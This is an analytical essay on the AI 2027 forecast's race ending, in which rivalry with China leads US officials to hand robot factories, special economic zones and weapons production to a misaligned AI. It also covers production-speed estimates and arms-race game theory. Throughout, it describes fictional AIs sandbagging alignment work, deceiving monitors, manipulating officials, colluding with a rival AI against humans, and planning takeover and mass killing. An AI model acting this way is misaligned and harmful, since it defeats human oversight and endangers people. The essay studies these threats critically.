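# The US–China arms race as the reason for giving AI control of factories and weapons in AI 2027

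## AI 2027 and the situation just before the handover

AI 2027 is a forecast about artificial intelligence, written as a story. The AI Futures Project, a small nonprofit research group in Berkeley, California, published it on April 3, 2025. The story follows a fictional American company, OpenBrain, whose AI systems take over its research and then become more capable than the people who supervise them. In October 2027 the story splits into two branches. One of them, the race ending, leads to a superintelligence (an AI far better than the best people at every kind of thinking) whose goals differ from those its makers intended. In mid-2028 that AI gains control of weapons production, robot factories and special economic zones. American officials agree to this transfer, the handover, because they want to arm quickly against China. Two years later the AI's successor kills almost everyone.

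A special economic zone is an area where a government suspends some of its ordinary rules to attract industry. China made Shenzhen, next to Hong Kong, such a zone in 1980 and let foreign firms build factories there on terms it offered almost nowhere else. In AI 2027, the exemptions go to factories and laboratories that an AI plans.

### Who wrote it and what they claim for it

In August 2021, Daniel Kokotajlo wrote a scenario, "What 2026 Looks Like", which held up well enough that people noticed. OpenAI hired him a year later. *Introducing AI 2027*, an Astral Codex Ten post by co-author Scott Alexander, presents AI 2027 as the sequel that Kokotajlo had promised but could not easily publish while at OpenAI. He left the company in 2024 and founded the AI Futures Project.

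In *50* (2026), an episode of the AI safety research podcast AXRP, competitive forecaster Eli Lifland described how the team divided the work on AI 2027. He wrote the first draft in early 2024 with some help from Kokotajlo. Thomas Larsen joined about six months later, Romeo Dean worked part-time on the forecasts of computing power and security, and Alexander rewrote several drafts to make them more engaging.

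Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues (2025) say they wrote *AI 2027* one period at a time, asking what would happen next until they reached an ending. They repeatedly scrapped the draft and started again. They drew on about 25 tabletop exercises, in which people act out a crisis in assigned roles, and on comments from more than 100 people, including dozens of experts in AI governance or technical work. They wrote the race ending first and added the other branch later because they also wanted to show a more hopeful outcome from roughly the same starting point.

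AI 2027 calls its scenario a best guess and gives its goal as predictive accuracy, not advice. Lifland said on AXRP that the team tried to write down what it thought most likely on the large questions, such as whether the AI is misaligned and how far the government gets involved. He gave the particular goals that the story assigns its AI perhaps a 10% or 20% chance, and said that any specific guess about them would be unlikely to be right. A reader can therefore take the government's growing reliance on a misaligned AI as something the team expected, and the exact sequence of zones and factories as one way it could happen. The exercises and the reviewers help to make the story coherent, but they are not evidence that governments would behave like this.

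The title caused some confusion about dates. The authors thought 2027 was the single most likely year (the mode) for AI to match top human experts. Their medians, the dates by which they thought this as likely as not, were later because they also allowed for much slower progress. Kokotajlo's median at publication was 2028, according to Lifland, and it later moved to around 2030. Then it began to move earlier. In the AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026), Kokotajlo moved his median for a more modest milestone, the point at which a leading company would rather lose its human programmers than its AI ones, from late 2029 to mid-2028.

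In the latest forecast, *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (November 10, 2026), Lifland, Halstead and colleagues expect a superhuman AI researcher at some point in 2027, provided that nobody deliberately slows AI progress. Such a system would be so good that a company would rather rely on it alone than on the world's best human researchers working without AI. They also give a 35–65% chance that AI able to automate all white-collar work will arrive before 2028. The biggest influence on their forecast was an estimate by METR, an organization that measures AI capabilities, that Anthropic is now making progress at about twice its historical rate. They judge the part of that speedup that comes from AI itself to be five months ahead of the AI 2027 scenario.

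### From the stolen model to the vote

OpenBrain's Chinese rival in the story is DeepCent, a stand-in for China's several strong AI companies. In mid-2026 the Chinese leadership starts to centralize the country's AI research around DeepCent. In February 2027 Chinese spies steal the weights of Agent-2, an OpenBrain model. Weights are the numbers that make up a trained model, so whoever copies them has the model. The United States retaliates with cyberattacks that do little damage, and both countries reposition military forces around Taiwan.

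An arms race is a buildup in which each side arms because the other does. Before 1914 Britain and Germany each planned battleships with an eye on the other's shipyards. What the two sides count in AI 2027, at this stage, is computing power and months of lead. Kokotajlo and colleagues give the balance for August 2027:

| | United States | China |
|---|---|---|
| Share of the world's AI computing power | 70% across all companies, 20% at OpenBrain alone | 10%, almost all of it working for DeepCent |
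| How much AI speeds up AI research | 25 times | 10 times |
| Position | In the lead | Two months behind |

Much of what each government does follows from these numbers. China cannot close the gap by building, since American export restrictions on chips are likely to widen it, so its hawks talk about moving against Taiwan, where most American AI chips are made. Its diplomats approach Washington about arms control, without success. American officials think they could lose their two-month lead. They discuss what a treaty might look like, but they prefer to increase the lead.

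The real rivalry has lagged behind this part of the story. In August 2026 the AI Futures Project judged that technical progress was running at roughly 70–90% of the story's speed, and that the gap between the best American and Chinese models was about seven months, close to the six months in the story's mid-2026 chapter. But the chapter's political predictions seemed wrong. The forecasters, who say they are not China experts, saw no sign that Beijing had merged its AI projects or was putting everything into acquiring chips.

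By September 2027 OpenBrain has Agent-4, which is better at AI research than any human and runs as 300,000 copies. It is misaligned, meaning its goals differ from those its developers meant to give it. Its training mostly rewarded success at hard tasks. Training also rewarded honesty, but outside a narrow range of checkable questions it could not distinguish honest answers from ones that only looked honest. AI 2027 compares the result to a chief executive who wants profit and obeys regulations only as far as he must.

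OpenBrain's safety team finds some evidence of this. Copies of Agent-4 get better at some alignment tasks when an older model, Agent-3, adds random noise to them, almost as if they had been using part of their ability to do that work badly. Probes of Agent-4's internal activity also detect a lot of thinking about deception and AI takeover. The team wants to shelve Agent-4 and go back to Agent-3. Its managers are interested, but the evidence is circumstantial and DeepCent is only two months behind.

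In October someone leaks the team's memo to the New York Times. The White House, which also worries about a private company holding so much power, sets up an Oversight Committee of company and government representatives. The committee hears both sides and votes 6–4 to keep using Agent-4. A 6–4 vote the other way leads to the slowdown ending. China matters a great deal to the decision, but so does the uncertainty of the evidence. The chief executive also offers a comfortable compromise of more safety training and better monitoring while development continues at almost full speed.

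OpenBrain applies some quick fixes, the warning signs go away, and Agent-4 continues its main job of designing a successor, Agent-5. Agent-5's only goal is to make the world safe for Agent-4, which in practice means gathering power and resources and removing threats. Agent-4 chooses this goal because it has not worked out its own ultimate goals and wants to keep its options open.

### November 2027: the refused pause

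In AI 2027, OpenBrain puts Agent-5 to work inside the company in November. DeepCent has slipped to three months behind, and China now badly wants both countries to slow down together. Its leader, the General Secretary, wants this because he understands that a sufficiently advanced American AI could bring down his government, and because China's own safety researchers have frightened him with their case for expecting misalignment. He offers unprecedented concessions in exchange for a treaty to pause, and most of the American public wants to negotiate. But when OpenBrain's leaders ask the President, "Why stop when we are winning?", he nods, and the race continues.

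This short exchange changes the argument for racing, which matters for everything that follows. In September and October, the case against stopping was that a unilateral pause could give China the lead, and the people who wanted to press on dismissed a last-minute treaty as extreme and unlikely. A month later, China proposes one. A pause by both countries would not threaten the US lead in the same way, so the old objection is much weaker, and the prospect of victory replaces it as the reason to race.

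In international relations, a security dilemma is a situation in which the steps one state takes for its own safety make another less safe, so both arm even though neither may want a fight. The rivalry fits this pattern fairly well in August 2027, when each government sees the other's AI program as a threat and speeds up its own. It fits much less well in November, when China has offered concessions to end the race and the United States declines because it likes its position. The rivalry that officials will cite in 2028 is therefore partly the result of a choice by the United States.

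There were respectable grounds for refusing the offer. China had stolen Agent-2 nine months earlier. A pause needs inspection, and although large datacenters are hard to hide, the American diplomats in the story already expect monitoring to raise technical problems that nuclear treaties never had. *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (2025), a collection of papers from Perry World House at the University of Pennsylvania, similarly argues that traditional arms control suits this technology badly, and proposes new arrangements instead. In the story, the President neither turns the offer down for such reasons nor tests it by opening talks.

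It is less clear how free the choice was. Shortly before the offer, Agent-5 had shown the Oversight Committee polished prototypes and raised the prospect of a decisive victory in the arms race, and the committee was jubilant. Some of the confidence behind the refusal may have come from that presentation. But the US had wanted to win before Agent-5 existed, and it had been just as indifferent to China's approaches in August.

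*AI 2027* does not endorse the President's answer. Lifland (2026), one of its authors, recommends nearly the reverse for the real world in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, a response to an essay by Anthropic's chief executive. He would pause AI research and development as soon as possible, partly to show China that the United States is serious, and then try very hard to negotiate a joint slowdown. He would resume only if that fails and China seems determined to race regardless, and then as slowly as possible without losing.

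### Mid-2028: control of the computers, not of the physical world

Agent-5's influence spreads quickly over the winter. By the end of 2027 cabinet-level officials, military leaders and the most powerful members of Congress can consult it directly, and most come to depend on it. By mid-2028 it has nearly complete autonomy inside OpenBrain and controls all of the company's computing power. It still needs permission for high-level decisions but almost always gets it. The older models that are supposed to monitor it no longer provide any check.

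AI 2027 says that in December 2027 Agent-5 could plausibly attempt an open coup, but that people could probably still "pull the plug". Humans have the advantage in physical capability, including access to nuclear weapons. By waiting a few years, Agent-5 would give up only a tiny fraction of the resources it might eventually collect in space, whereas it could lose everything in a failed coup. So it works through the existing political system and mostly follows the rules.

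Escaping from the company would not help the AI much either. As Lifland pointed out on AXRP, the leading companies own most of the advanced chips, so a runaway copy would have little to run on and a fair chance of getting caught. An AI that stays and keeps the company's trust gets to use its chips and also gains influence with the government.

In early 2028, the AI still depends on people. Its datacenters need electricity, cooling, repairs and a supply of new chips, and human workers provide nearly all of that. If it killed them too soon, it would not survive for long. According to Lifland, the AI waits until 2030 to kill people because it wants to be extremely sure that it can survive on its own. Robots that can build factories, and factories that can build more robots, would give it that assurance. They would also reduce humans' military advantage, particularly if some of them made weapons.

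Agent-4 would want factories even if nobody threatened it. While designing its successor, it thinks about how much it could learn if it could direct the whole world's industrial and scientific resources.

The timing is a weak point in this account. AI 2027 treats December 2027 as probably the last month in which humans had a plausible chance of keeping control, and Lifland put the point of no return at about the same time. If Agent-5 is that secure, two more years of preparation look excessive. Lifland allowed that it might be "a bit of a weird combination" for an AI to be so confident of its hold over people and so unsure of its industrial base, and said that the team had not thought much about the exact timing. The need for an industrial base is easier to defend than the schedule, because control of OpenBrain's computers does not by itself produce factories. To build them, Agent-5 needs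 land, building permits, capital and a large human workforce, and in mid-2028 it still has to get these from people.

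## How weapons production, robot factories and special zones pass to the AI

AI 2027 gives no date for the transfer of the special zones and weapons to the AI. It describes no debate or vote on the transfer, whereas in October 2027 a committee heard two sides and voted. The transfer takes up a few paragraphs of the chapter on 2028. Different people agree to different parts of it, each for reasons that make sense to them, and by the end of the year Agent-5 runs the factories that it lacked in the spring.

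### Who agrees to what

Agent-5's copies work at roughly 200 times human speed, so by mid-2028, half a year has given the collective about a century to think. But it has only a few months' experience of most real-world professions, and for a while some people remain better at niche skills.

OpenBrain has also released Agent-5 to the public, based on a safety case (a structured argument that a system is safe) showing that it would refuse malicious requests. AI 2027 adds in a note that this particular safety case is true. Workers lose their jobs quickly, but copies of Agent-5 in government manage the change so well that people are content to go. Tax revenue grows as fast as the economy, and politicians spend generously on the unemployed. So when the military question comes up, money is plentiful, many people want work, and few are angry.

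Agent-5 then convinces the American military that China is using DeepCent's models to build terrifying new weapons. It names drones, robots, interceptors (which destroy incoming missiles) and advanced hypersonic missiles, which can maneuver while flying at more than five times the speed of sound. It also warns of an AI-assisted nuclear first strike, an attack meant to destroy a rival's nuclear forces before the rival can use them. It promises to deliver weapons within a few months that can resist whatever China produces.

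The commanders' only reservation is about taking humans out of the loop, which means letting a weapon or command system act without a person's approval. They still speed up the deployment of Agent-5 in the armed forces and the companies that supply them. The story does not specify which approvals they give up. It could be the choice of targets or only the sign-off on new designs, which would leave humans with very different amounts of control.

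In Beijing the Chinese AIs make the same argument, which AI 2027 covers in one sentence. Both governments then set up networks of special economic zones to speed their military buildup. AI acts as central planner in these zones, deciding what each factory makes and where the steel and electricity go, which thousands of separate firms would decide in a market economy.

Wall Street invests trillions of dollars in the special zones, and people who have lost their jobs to AI move there for very high salaries and a share of the equity. Agent-5's public release has thus, in effect, supplied the workforce for its factories. Agent-5 instructs the workers in every detail of construction through smartphones and augmented-reality glasses. Kokotajlo told 80,000 Hours, a careers nonprofit with a podcast, that a company could hire people who know nothing about building, and a superintelligence watching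 through their phones would coach them through each part.

Nobody in the story gives Agent-5 legal ownership of anything. Presumably the investors and OpenBrain own the plants, and the government could reinstate the rules it waived. But the designs are generations ahead of what human engineers produce, so the owners would struggle to run the factories without Agent-5. Its control of the zones comes from that dependence and from the well-established habit of accepting its recommendations.

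### The weapons on offer

In a footnote, AI 2027 gives five examples of what Agent-5 might offer and calls the list very incomplete. Two are machines: a fleet of perhaps a few thousand undersea drones that would find and follow enemy nuclear submarines, and a small explosive drone that a few spies could smuggle in large numbers to within range of bases and datacenters. In the other three, Agent-5 itself would analyze intelligence, command forces, and run espionage and counterespionage. The case for putting it in command is that it beats every human strategist in every wargame and simulation.

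More than half of the items on this list need no factory, because Agent-5 already exists and the military only has to connect it. An officer who accepts the package for its hardware therefore gives Agent-5 access to military systems before any new submarines arrive. By the time the first new weapons leave the zones, the AI that designed them may also be reading the intelligence reports on which the next order depends.

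The undersea drones also conflict with the promise that the weapons are for defense. Nuclear states keep missile submarines at sea so that some of their weapons will survive a surprise attack and can be used to retaliate, in what is called a second strike. A drone fleet that could destroy all those submarines at once would make a surprise attack much more attractive. If the US ordered one out of fear of a Chinese first strike, the order would look to Beijing like preparation for an American one. The security dilemma is sharper here than in August 2027, and a single adviser now draws up the order.

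### What the story leaves open about China

AI 2027 never says that Agent-5's claims about China are false. Agent-5 is misaligned, but the story does not require it to be lying. By 2029 both countries are full of new weapons, including insect-sized drones that can poison soldiers before being noticed, bird-sized drones that hunt the insect-sized ones, new intercontinental missiles and new interceptors. Most of what Agent-5 warned of in mid-2028 has come true within a year or so, and only the planned first strike remains unconfirmed.

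The weapons China later had do not show whether the warning was accurate when it was given. China may already have been building them, since DeepCent-2 was mildly superhuman in early 2028 and the Chinese government had strong reason to arm after the President refused its offer of a treaty. Or China may have had little more than plans, and built the weapons because the United States started building its own and the Chinese AIs were making the same argument in Beijing. Either way, an American general looking back from 2029 would see the same arsenal and probably conclude that the adviser had been right.

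Before Agent-5 warns the generals, it and DeepCent-2 have already agreed to support each other's interests against the humans, which is a reason not to take its warnings at face value. Each AI is then urging its own government to arm against a rival whose AI is its partner. Agent-5 therefore has much less to fear from China than it tells the generals they have. The weapons it warns about could still be real and dangerous, and the generals would still be right to fear them.

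### Motive, argument and cover

In these chapters, the US–China rivalry motivates the humans, gives the AI an argument to make, and hides the factories' main purpose. These roles are separate, so evidence for one is not evidence for the others.

American officials wanted to beat China throughout 2027, starting before Agent-5 existed, and they would want robots in 2028 whoever advised them. Kokotajlo argued on 80,000 Hours that if China builds an army of self-replicating robots and the industrial base behind it, and the United States does not, the United States will lose wars. He added that money would be a reason to build the robots and industry even without China.

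Citing the rivalry lets Agent-5 ask for what it wants in terms its listeners already accept. In its summary of the story, the AI Futures Project calls the race with China an "excuse" for ever broader deployment, and adds that persuading people was easy because they wanted to deploy the AI anyway. The project thinks the story would still make sense if Agent-5 were only as good at politics as a typical corporate lobbyist.

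An honest AI might well give the same advice. Kokotajlo expects superintelligences to conclude, correctly, that one country racing while the other does not is an existential danger, and to tell the leaders around them. If he is right, a general who hears this advice learns almost nothing about the AI's goals, because a loyal AI and a treacherous one would both give it.

Governments created the zones to arm themselves, but most of the new capacity goes into building more capacity, and only the remainder makes weapons and consumer goods. This may look suspicious, but it gives the AI cover, because a loyal planner who only wanted America to win a long contest would also build machine tools first and missiles later. Binder (2026), in *AGI Will Set Off an Industrial Explosion*, points out that in an economy that doubles every year, a two-year head start means four times the production.

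For the first year or two, a plan to arm the country and a plan for an AI takeover require nearly the same factories, so inspectors touring the zones would find nothing out of place. The plans diverge once the military reason for building goes away. In AI 2027, both countries agree in 2029 to end the arms buildup, but the zones keep spreading, and by then it is late to object.

The summary also gives a different reason for the robots. In the full story the zones exist to speed a military buildup, while in the summary the United States industrializes so that "the AI can operate more efficiently", with no mention of weapons. The two accounts are compatible, but the weapons were apparently not considered essential enough to keep in the short version.

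### From a million cars to a million robots

By the end of 2028, the zones produce a million new robots a month. AI 2027 explains how production might reach that level in its slowdown ending, where a similar buildup starts in February. The United States makes about a million cars a month. If a company bought 10% of the car factories and converted them, it might make 100,000 robots a month, assuming one robot for each car. OpenBrain is worth $10 trillion at that point, so a fraction of a percent of its shares would pay for the factories.

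That estimate accounts for a tenth of the target of one million robots. The rest has to come from further conversions, from new factories that the first robots help build, or from robots that are simpler to make than cars. AI 2027 does count autonomous vehicles and specialized assembly-line equipment toward the million, as well as humanoids.

The difficulty of reaching a million robots a month depends heavily on what counts as a robot. In *How Fast Could Robot Production Scale Up?*, a study for the research institute Epoch AI, Denain and Rivière (2026) estimate that the world made about 33 million wheeled robots in 2025, most of them vacuum cleaners, along with 16 million drones and about 16,000 humanoids. Counting wheeled robots and drones, the world passed a million a month some time ago. Reaching that rate with humanoids alone would mean making 12 million a year, 750 times the 2025 figure.

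Kokotajlo and colleagues suggest that the robot economy would then double in about a year, or less while the zones can trade with the ordinary economy. Their argument starts with Tesla's Shanghai factory, which makes about 750,000 vehicles a year at roughly two tons each, or 1.5 million tons of cars. The Empire State Building weighs 365,000 tons and has 2.77 million square feet of floor. The factory has 4.5 million square feet but should weigh less per square foot because it is low and wide, so it probably weighs well under a million tons. It therefore produces more than its own weight in cars every year. Factories that made factory parts instead of cars might copy themselves at a similar pace.

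This comparison considers only the last stage of production. The steel mills, battery plants and mines that supply the Shanghai factory would have to double too. AI 2027 refers readers to a longer treatment that it basically agrees with, the "Industrial Explosion" section of a report by the research group Forethought. But Binder's calculation is the best check on the figure because it includes the suppliers. He uses the US government's input-output tables, which record what each of 402 industries buys from the others, to calculate how fast all of them could grow if robots did all the work and all the output went into expansion. With 2017 production methods and no new technology, physical output would double about once a year. With construction delays, doubling would take a little under two years.

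*The AI Industrial Explosion Part 3* starts from the same one-year figure, allows for faster building and cheaper production methods, and arrives at a central estimate of four to eight months. A doubling time of about a year for a fully automated economy is therefore quite defensible, and may be cautious.

Binder also modeled the transition to that economy, and found that overall production would take several years to double for the first time. Autonomous robots are few at the start, the machine tools for making more are scarce, and investors would bid against one another for both. Electricity generation would take about four years to double for the first time. He assumes an AI that matches human workers, without superintelligence, so his transition should be slower than the one in AI 2027. Still, several years is much longer than six months, and the difference falls in the period that the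 story covers.

### How much growth fits before 2030

AI 2027 describes economic growth accelerating by about 1.5 orders of magnitude over a few years, which is a factor of about 32 (10^1.5). Today's world economy doubles roughly every twenty years, so at 32 times that rate it would double in about 0.63 years, or seven and a half months.

In the story the robot economy has filled the old zones, the new zones and large parts of the ocean by early 2030. From the start of July 2028 to the end of February 2030 is 20 months, which leaves room for the following growth:

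| Doubling time | Doublings in 20 months | Size at the end, if 1 at the start |
|---|---|---|
| 20 years (today's economy) | 0.08 | 1.06 |
| 12 months (zones without outside trade) | 1.7 | 3.2 |
| 7.5 months (growth 1.5 orders of magnitude faster) | 2.7 | 6.3 |
| 4 months (fast end of the input-output estimates) | 5 | 32 |

The story's imagery suggests more than two or three doublings. If output is a million robots a month at the end of 2028 and doubles every seven and a half months, it reaches about 3.6 million a month by the end of February 2030, by which time the zones have made about 30 million robots in all. Denain and Rivière estimate that a humanoid factory makes about 0.09 robots a year per square foot of floor. At that rate, making 3.6 million robots a month would take around 45 square kilometers of factory floor, less than the area of Manhattan.

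Power plants, mines, chip factories and laboratories would take far more room than the final assembly of robots. If they took a hundred times as much, the whole complex would cover about 4,500 square kilometers, a little less than Delaware. AI 2027 does not give the size of the zones, so it is unclear whether this would fill them. It could certainly overcrowd a few dozen industrial districts, so the pressure for new zones in late 2029 is believable.

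Covering one percent of the ocean's surface, about 3.6 million square kilometers, would take between nine and ten more doublings, or about six years at this rate. AI 2027's appendix describes a much faster robot economy that resembles a new kind of algae, doubles twice a day and covers the seas in two months. But AI 2027 puts that rate about four orders of magnitude above today's growth, and the rate in its story only 1.5 orders above. Either growth speeds up enormously in the last months before the takeover, or the image of the crowded ocean is less exact than the rest of the arithmetic.

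Compound growth also explains little of what happens in 2028. If the robot economy began at 1% of the size of the human one and doubled every seven and a half months, it would still need about four years to catch up. It grows faster at first because it can absorb what already exists. AI 2027 notes that trade matters most when the robot economy is young, depends on outside shipments, and has a whole human economy to cannibalize. In that period, Agent-5 gains more from buying a car plant than from having its robots build one. Most of the early speed therefore depends on human consent, from sellers, workers and the officials who waive permits.

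### The dispute over speed

The main precedent for so rapid a conversion is the American car industry's move into bombers in the Second World War. Alexander told the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, in *2027 Intelligence Explosion*, that this was the fastest conversion the team could find. It took about three years, with many silly mistakes, to get from the decision to factories producing a bomber an hour. He guessed that the job could go three times faster and take about a year, because a superintelligence would avoid those mistakes and the government would clear obstacles in an arms race.

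The figures are right, but the example is of a new factory rather than a converted one. Ford built the plant that reached a bomber an hour, Willow Run in Michigan, specifically to mass-produce B-24s, according to The Henry Ford's *Henry Ford at Willow Run Bomber Plant Construction Site, 1941*, a museum catalog entry. The first bomber came off the line within 14 months of groundbreaking, and Ford needed another two years to reach its promised rate, according to The Washtenaw Voice's *Ypsilanti's oldest claim to fame*. By March 1944 the plant was finishing one every 63 minutes (the date is from The Henry Ford's *6,000th B-24 Bomber at Ford Motor Company Willow Run Plant*). So "about three years" is right for a new factory run by a car company using car-making methods. Converting an existing assembly line to a new product can be faster. Denain and Rivière estimate six to ten months for an American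 car plant today, compared with two years or more for a new factory in most Western countries.

Between September 1940 and December 1941, the Army issued eight design changes to the aircraft Willow Run was to build, and later changes delayed and sometimes stopped production. In AI 2027 one planner designs the robots and runs the factories, which would remove much of the friction between customer and builder. But its designs are generations ahead of anything in service, and faults in new machines tend to appear in use. A planner that learns quickly from those faults would have reason to change the designs often, so some of the delay would probably return.

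Kokotajlo guesses "maybe five times faster", and the appendix to AI 2027 uses the same number. The threefold and fivefold estimates are closer than they look because they roughly fit the same timeline, measured from different starting points. A threefold speedup cuts three years to one, roughly the time from Agent-5's arrival in late 2027 to production of a million robots a month. A fivefold speedup cuts it to about seven months, roughly the time from the creation of the zones to the same point.

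Kokotajlo told 80,000 Hours that he reasons from the range of human ability. The best industrial managers seem much faster than very good ones, who are noticeably faster than average ones, which suggests that human managers are nowhere near a natural limit. If Elon Musk can build factories twice as fast as other leading industrialists, a superintelligence should be at least twice as fast as Musk. Kokotajlo says there is no real data on this. The authors also cite a remark by Nvidia's chief executive that Musk built one of the world's largest datacenters in about a tenth of the usual time, and say they would forecast much faster growth if they took it literally.

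The argument shows that management matters, but it is weaker on how much time better management can save. If half of a three-year project is spent on things that nobody can hurry, such as concrete curing or a machine tool crossing an ocean, then flawless management of the other half still leaves a year and a half. Kokotajlo replies to objections of this kind that regulation, shortages and slow learning were also present in the wartime cases, so the starting figure already includes them, and that a superintelligence should overcome them faster than people did. He had looked into several minerals that critics proposed as hard limits and found none that came close to changing the scenario. His reply answers objections about permits and lithium better than it answers the objection that some steps, such as curing concrete, take a fixed amount of time.

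Patel expected much slower progress. Kokotajlo asked him when the automated factories could keep running if every human died, assuming an army of superintelligences in early 2028 and a President eager to deploy them against China. Patel guessed "maybe 2040", but said he would need to work through the numbers. He doubted the comparison with wartime bomber production because bombers were much simpler than humanoid robots. Alexander replied that the bomber factories were simpler too.

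Patel's deeper objection was that technologies depend on one another across a whole economy. A million superintelligences trying to cure cancer in the 1960s might first have had to invent modern chips, then spend decades improving the plants that make them. A Roman emperor who wanted an industrial revolution would have known roughly what he needed but had no idea what to do next. Kokotajlo liked the Roman analogy, but thought a superintelligence would learn more from each experiment than any human could and so complete the same steps faster. He also separated ordinary robots from the exotic inventions, such as nanotechnology, that Patel found hardest to believe. Several firms already make humanoid robots, and only the robots matter to the plot, because they let the AI survive without people. The two men differed by about ten years on the robots.

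The Epoch AI study allows a rough test, because Denain and Rivière assume that ordinary people run everything and leave out robots that build robots. They imagine a surge in demand at the end of 2027. They think that production of 5–10 million humanoids a year is plausible three years later, and that more than 15 million would need unusual luck. The main constraint is precision reducers, the gears that let a small motor lift a heavy limb. Current output would support only about 500,000 humanoids a year, and they think a surge could raise it 10 to 30 times. AI 2027 has 12 million robots a year at the end of 2028, one year after the same starting point. If those were mostly humanoids, superintelligence would have to do in one year what people might do in three with good luck. This matches the factor of three that Alexander guessed, which is a bold assumption but not a far-fetched one.

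Their wartime data are less encouraging. During the Second World War, American fighter production multiplied by 2.8 each year and tank production by about 4.5, which means doubling every six to eight months. The country reached that pace, which resembles AI 2027's, for particular weapons by taking factories and metal away from other uses. Synthetic rubber, which started from almost nothing, took four years to become an industry even with vast public money. Kokotajlo pointed to Ukraine, where he thought drone production had risen from perhaps a few hundred a year to several million. Small drones can be made in workshops without large factories, but annual growth in world production of them rose only from 11% to 32%.

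*AI 2040*, a later scenario from the AI Futures Project, still includes fast economic growth. It describes what the team thinks governments should do, and in it a deal between the United States and China delays superintelligence until 2040. Even with that delay, Rodriguez and Cox describe the scenario's economic growth as "roughly doubling every year".

The evidence favors a buildup faster than Patel's twelve years if superintelligence exists, but probably slower than six months from the first zone to a million robots a month, unless most of the robots are simple ones. The exact speed matters less to the handover than one might expect, because the generals and the governments consent at the start. But with a slower buildup, the arms race would have to justify the AI's control for longer. Agent-5 promises new weapons within months, and if they took five years, the commanders would have time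 to notice that most of the steel was going into more factories. At Patel's pace, the fear of China would have to last through several American elections, while the AI still needed human workers to keep its datacenters running.

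## The view that rivalry with China makes governments let go

Scott Alexander made this case most directly in the interview with Dwarkesh Patel that launched AI 2027, in response to the economist Tyler Cowen. Cowen had said on an earlier episode of Patel's podcast that bottlenecks would hold AI back. Many of these bottlenecks are regulations. Alexander summarized the worry this way: a "country of geniuses" (a datacenter full of very capable AIs) might produce some very cool theories but never affect the wider economy.

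Alexander agreed that this could happen. Without an arms race, he said, the geniuses would sit in their datacenter until somebody let them out. But he expected China to reach superintelligence at around the same time as the United States, and officials in both countries to reason that whoever put it to work first would gain a big advantage. Each government would then waive the rules that Cowen's argument relied on. Alexander imagined zones in deserts and other thinly populated places, with workers arriving by bus and housing built beside the factories, as it was in the wartime bomber program.

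This is mainly a claim about timing. Alexander said that with China as a rival, the AIs would be released "sooner rather than later", not that nobody would release them otherwise. He also gave a second cause, that the AIs would keep asking. His co-author Kokotajlo thinks money would be a reason to build the robots even without a rival. But timing matters a great deal, because a misaligned AI depends on people while it waits for permits.

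The story's structure gives Alexander some support. Kokotajlo told Patel that both endings include the 2028 arms buildup, although the AI is loyal in one and treacherous in the other. In both, the rivalry leads to factories being built under AI direction, and what happens to people afterward depends on the AI's goals.

According to this argument, industry run by AI gives a decisive military edge, and waiting for human approval slows that industry down. Neither government can check whether the other is holding back, so each gives AI control, even if both would prefer that neither did.

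### How large the military edge would be

*Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung, 2026) collects the main reasons for expecting a decisive edge. Some analysts worry that AI could remove a rival's nuclear deterrent, either by finding and destroying its submarines and mobile missile launchers or by building a missile defense that nothing gets through. But the political scientist James Fearon argues that countermeasures could defeat such attempts, and that even a superintelligence would struggle to overcome them. Others expect spies to wipe out any lead, much as Chinese spies do in AI 2027 when they steal Agent-2.

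The industrial advantage depends on how long one side waits. Suppose each country's robot economy starts at the same size and doubles every year. A three-month head start, which is OpenBrain's lead in November 2027, would then leave the United States with 19% more production than China. That lead would be useful but would not decide a war. If China never started, however, the American robot economy would be eight times its original size after three years, and China would have none. So the military case against refusing forever is strong, but it is much weaker against a few months of extra testing.

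Three months of design work by a superintelligence might produce weapons that the other side cannot counter, and then 19%, which measures only quantity, would badly understate the lead. Nobody knows how likely this is, but the argument only requires leaders to believe it could happen. Rendall and colleagues make a similar point about nuclear first strikes, arguing that even unjustified fears could make states quicker to attack in a crisis.

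### What human approval costs

Most of the work in the special zones is construction. If a factory takes seven months to build, a one-week review of the plan by an official adds about 3% to the schedule. The delay sounds intolerable when measured in Agent-5's thinking time, because Agent-5 thinks at 200 times human speed and loses almost four years of thinking for each week of review.

Reviews cause long delays when many are done one after another. Twenty reviews of a week each would lengthen the same project by about two thirds, and large industrial projects often need many separate permits. These delays are a good reason to combine reviews and staff them better, but a weak reason to abolish them.

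Weapons in combat are different because an interceptor may have only seconds to hit a fast missile, and a person who has to approve each shot could easily be too slow. The generals in AI 2027 worry about this sort of delegation, but the time pressure that justifies it does not apply to designing next year's missile or choosing where to build a steel mill. A government could let AI fire the interceptors and still require a person to approve missile designs and mill sites.

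Making an AI safer could reduce its performance as well as take time. Kempkey, Boddy and Ge-Wang (2026), in *Non-Great-Power Conflict and AI Risk*, say that much of the danger depends on how much performance is lost, which they treat as an open question. If a well-aligned AI fights as well as a badly aligned one, a frightened government has little to gain from neglecting safety. They also point out that war can make commanders more cautious about new systems, because a failure in battle can be disastrous.

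### Whether anyone can see restraint

Rendall and colleagues note that AI is harder to count than planes or missiles, and that estimates of what it can do are often wrong. They are unsure whether states would accept the monitoring that an agreement needs. In the long run, they expect better algorithms to let people build superintelligence on widely available hardware, which would make inspection harder still.

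Human control of factories and weapons is the kind of restraint that a rival would find hardest to confirm, even if both sides were sincere. Satellites can photograph new factories and power lines, but they cannot show whether a human planner or an AI decides what the factories make. Similarly, a drone that needs a person's approval before firing may look identical to one that does not, and its owner might be able to remove that requirement with a software update.

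Still, a government that cannot confirm a rival's restraint can look for signs of a race. Rendall and colleagues find no sign in China's public statements or actions that it is trying to beat the United States to superintelligence. Nor do they see the secrecy and technology controls that surrounded the nuclear arms race. The United States has itself allowed Nvidia to ship its H200 chips to China under certain conditions, which seems inconsistent with a race. But Rendall and colleagues warn that China may feel compelled to join one if Americans keep insisting that it has begun. Patel similarly told Alexander and Kokotajlo that China is more likely to race if it sees the United States doing so.

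### A game for two governments

A simple game with illustrative payoffs shows how these steps fit together. Two governments each choose whether to hand their arms industry to an AI or hold back. If both hold back, each gets 3. If only one hands over, it gets 4 and the other gets 1. If both hand over, their advantages cancel out and each gets 2. Each handover carries an independent risk, p, that the AI takes over, in which case everyone gets 0.

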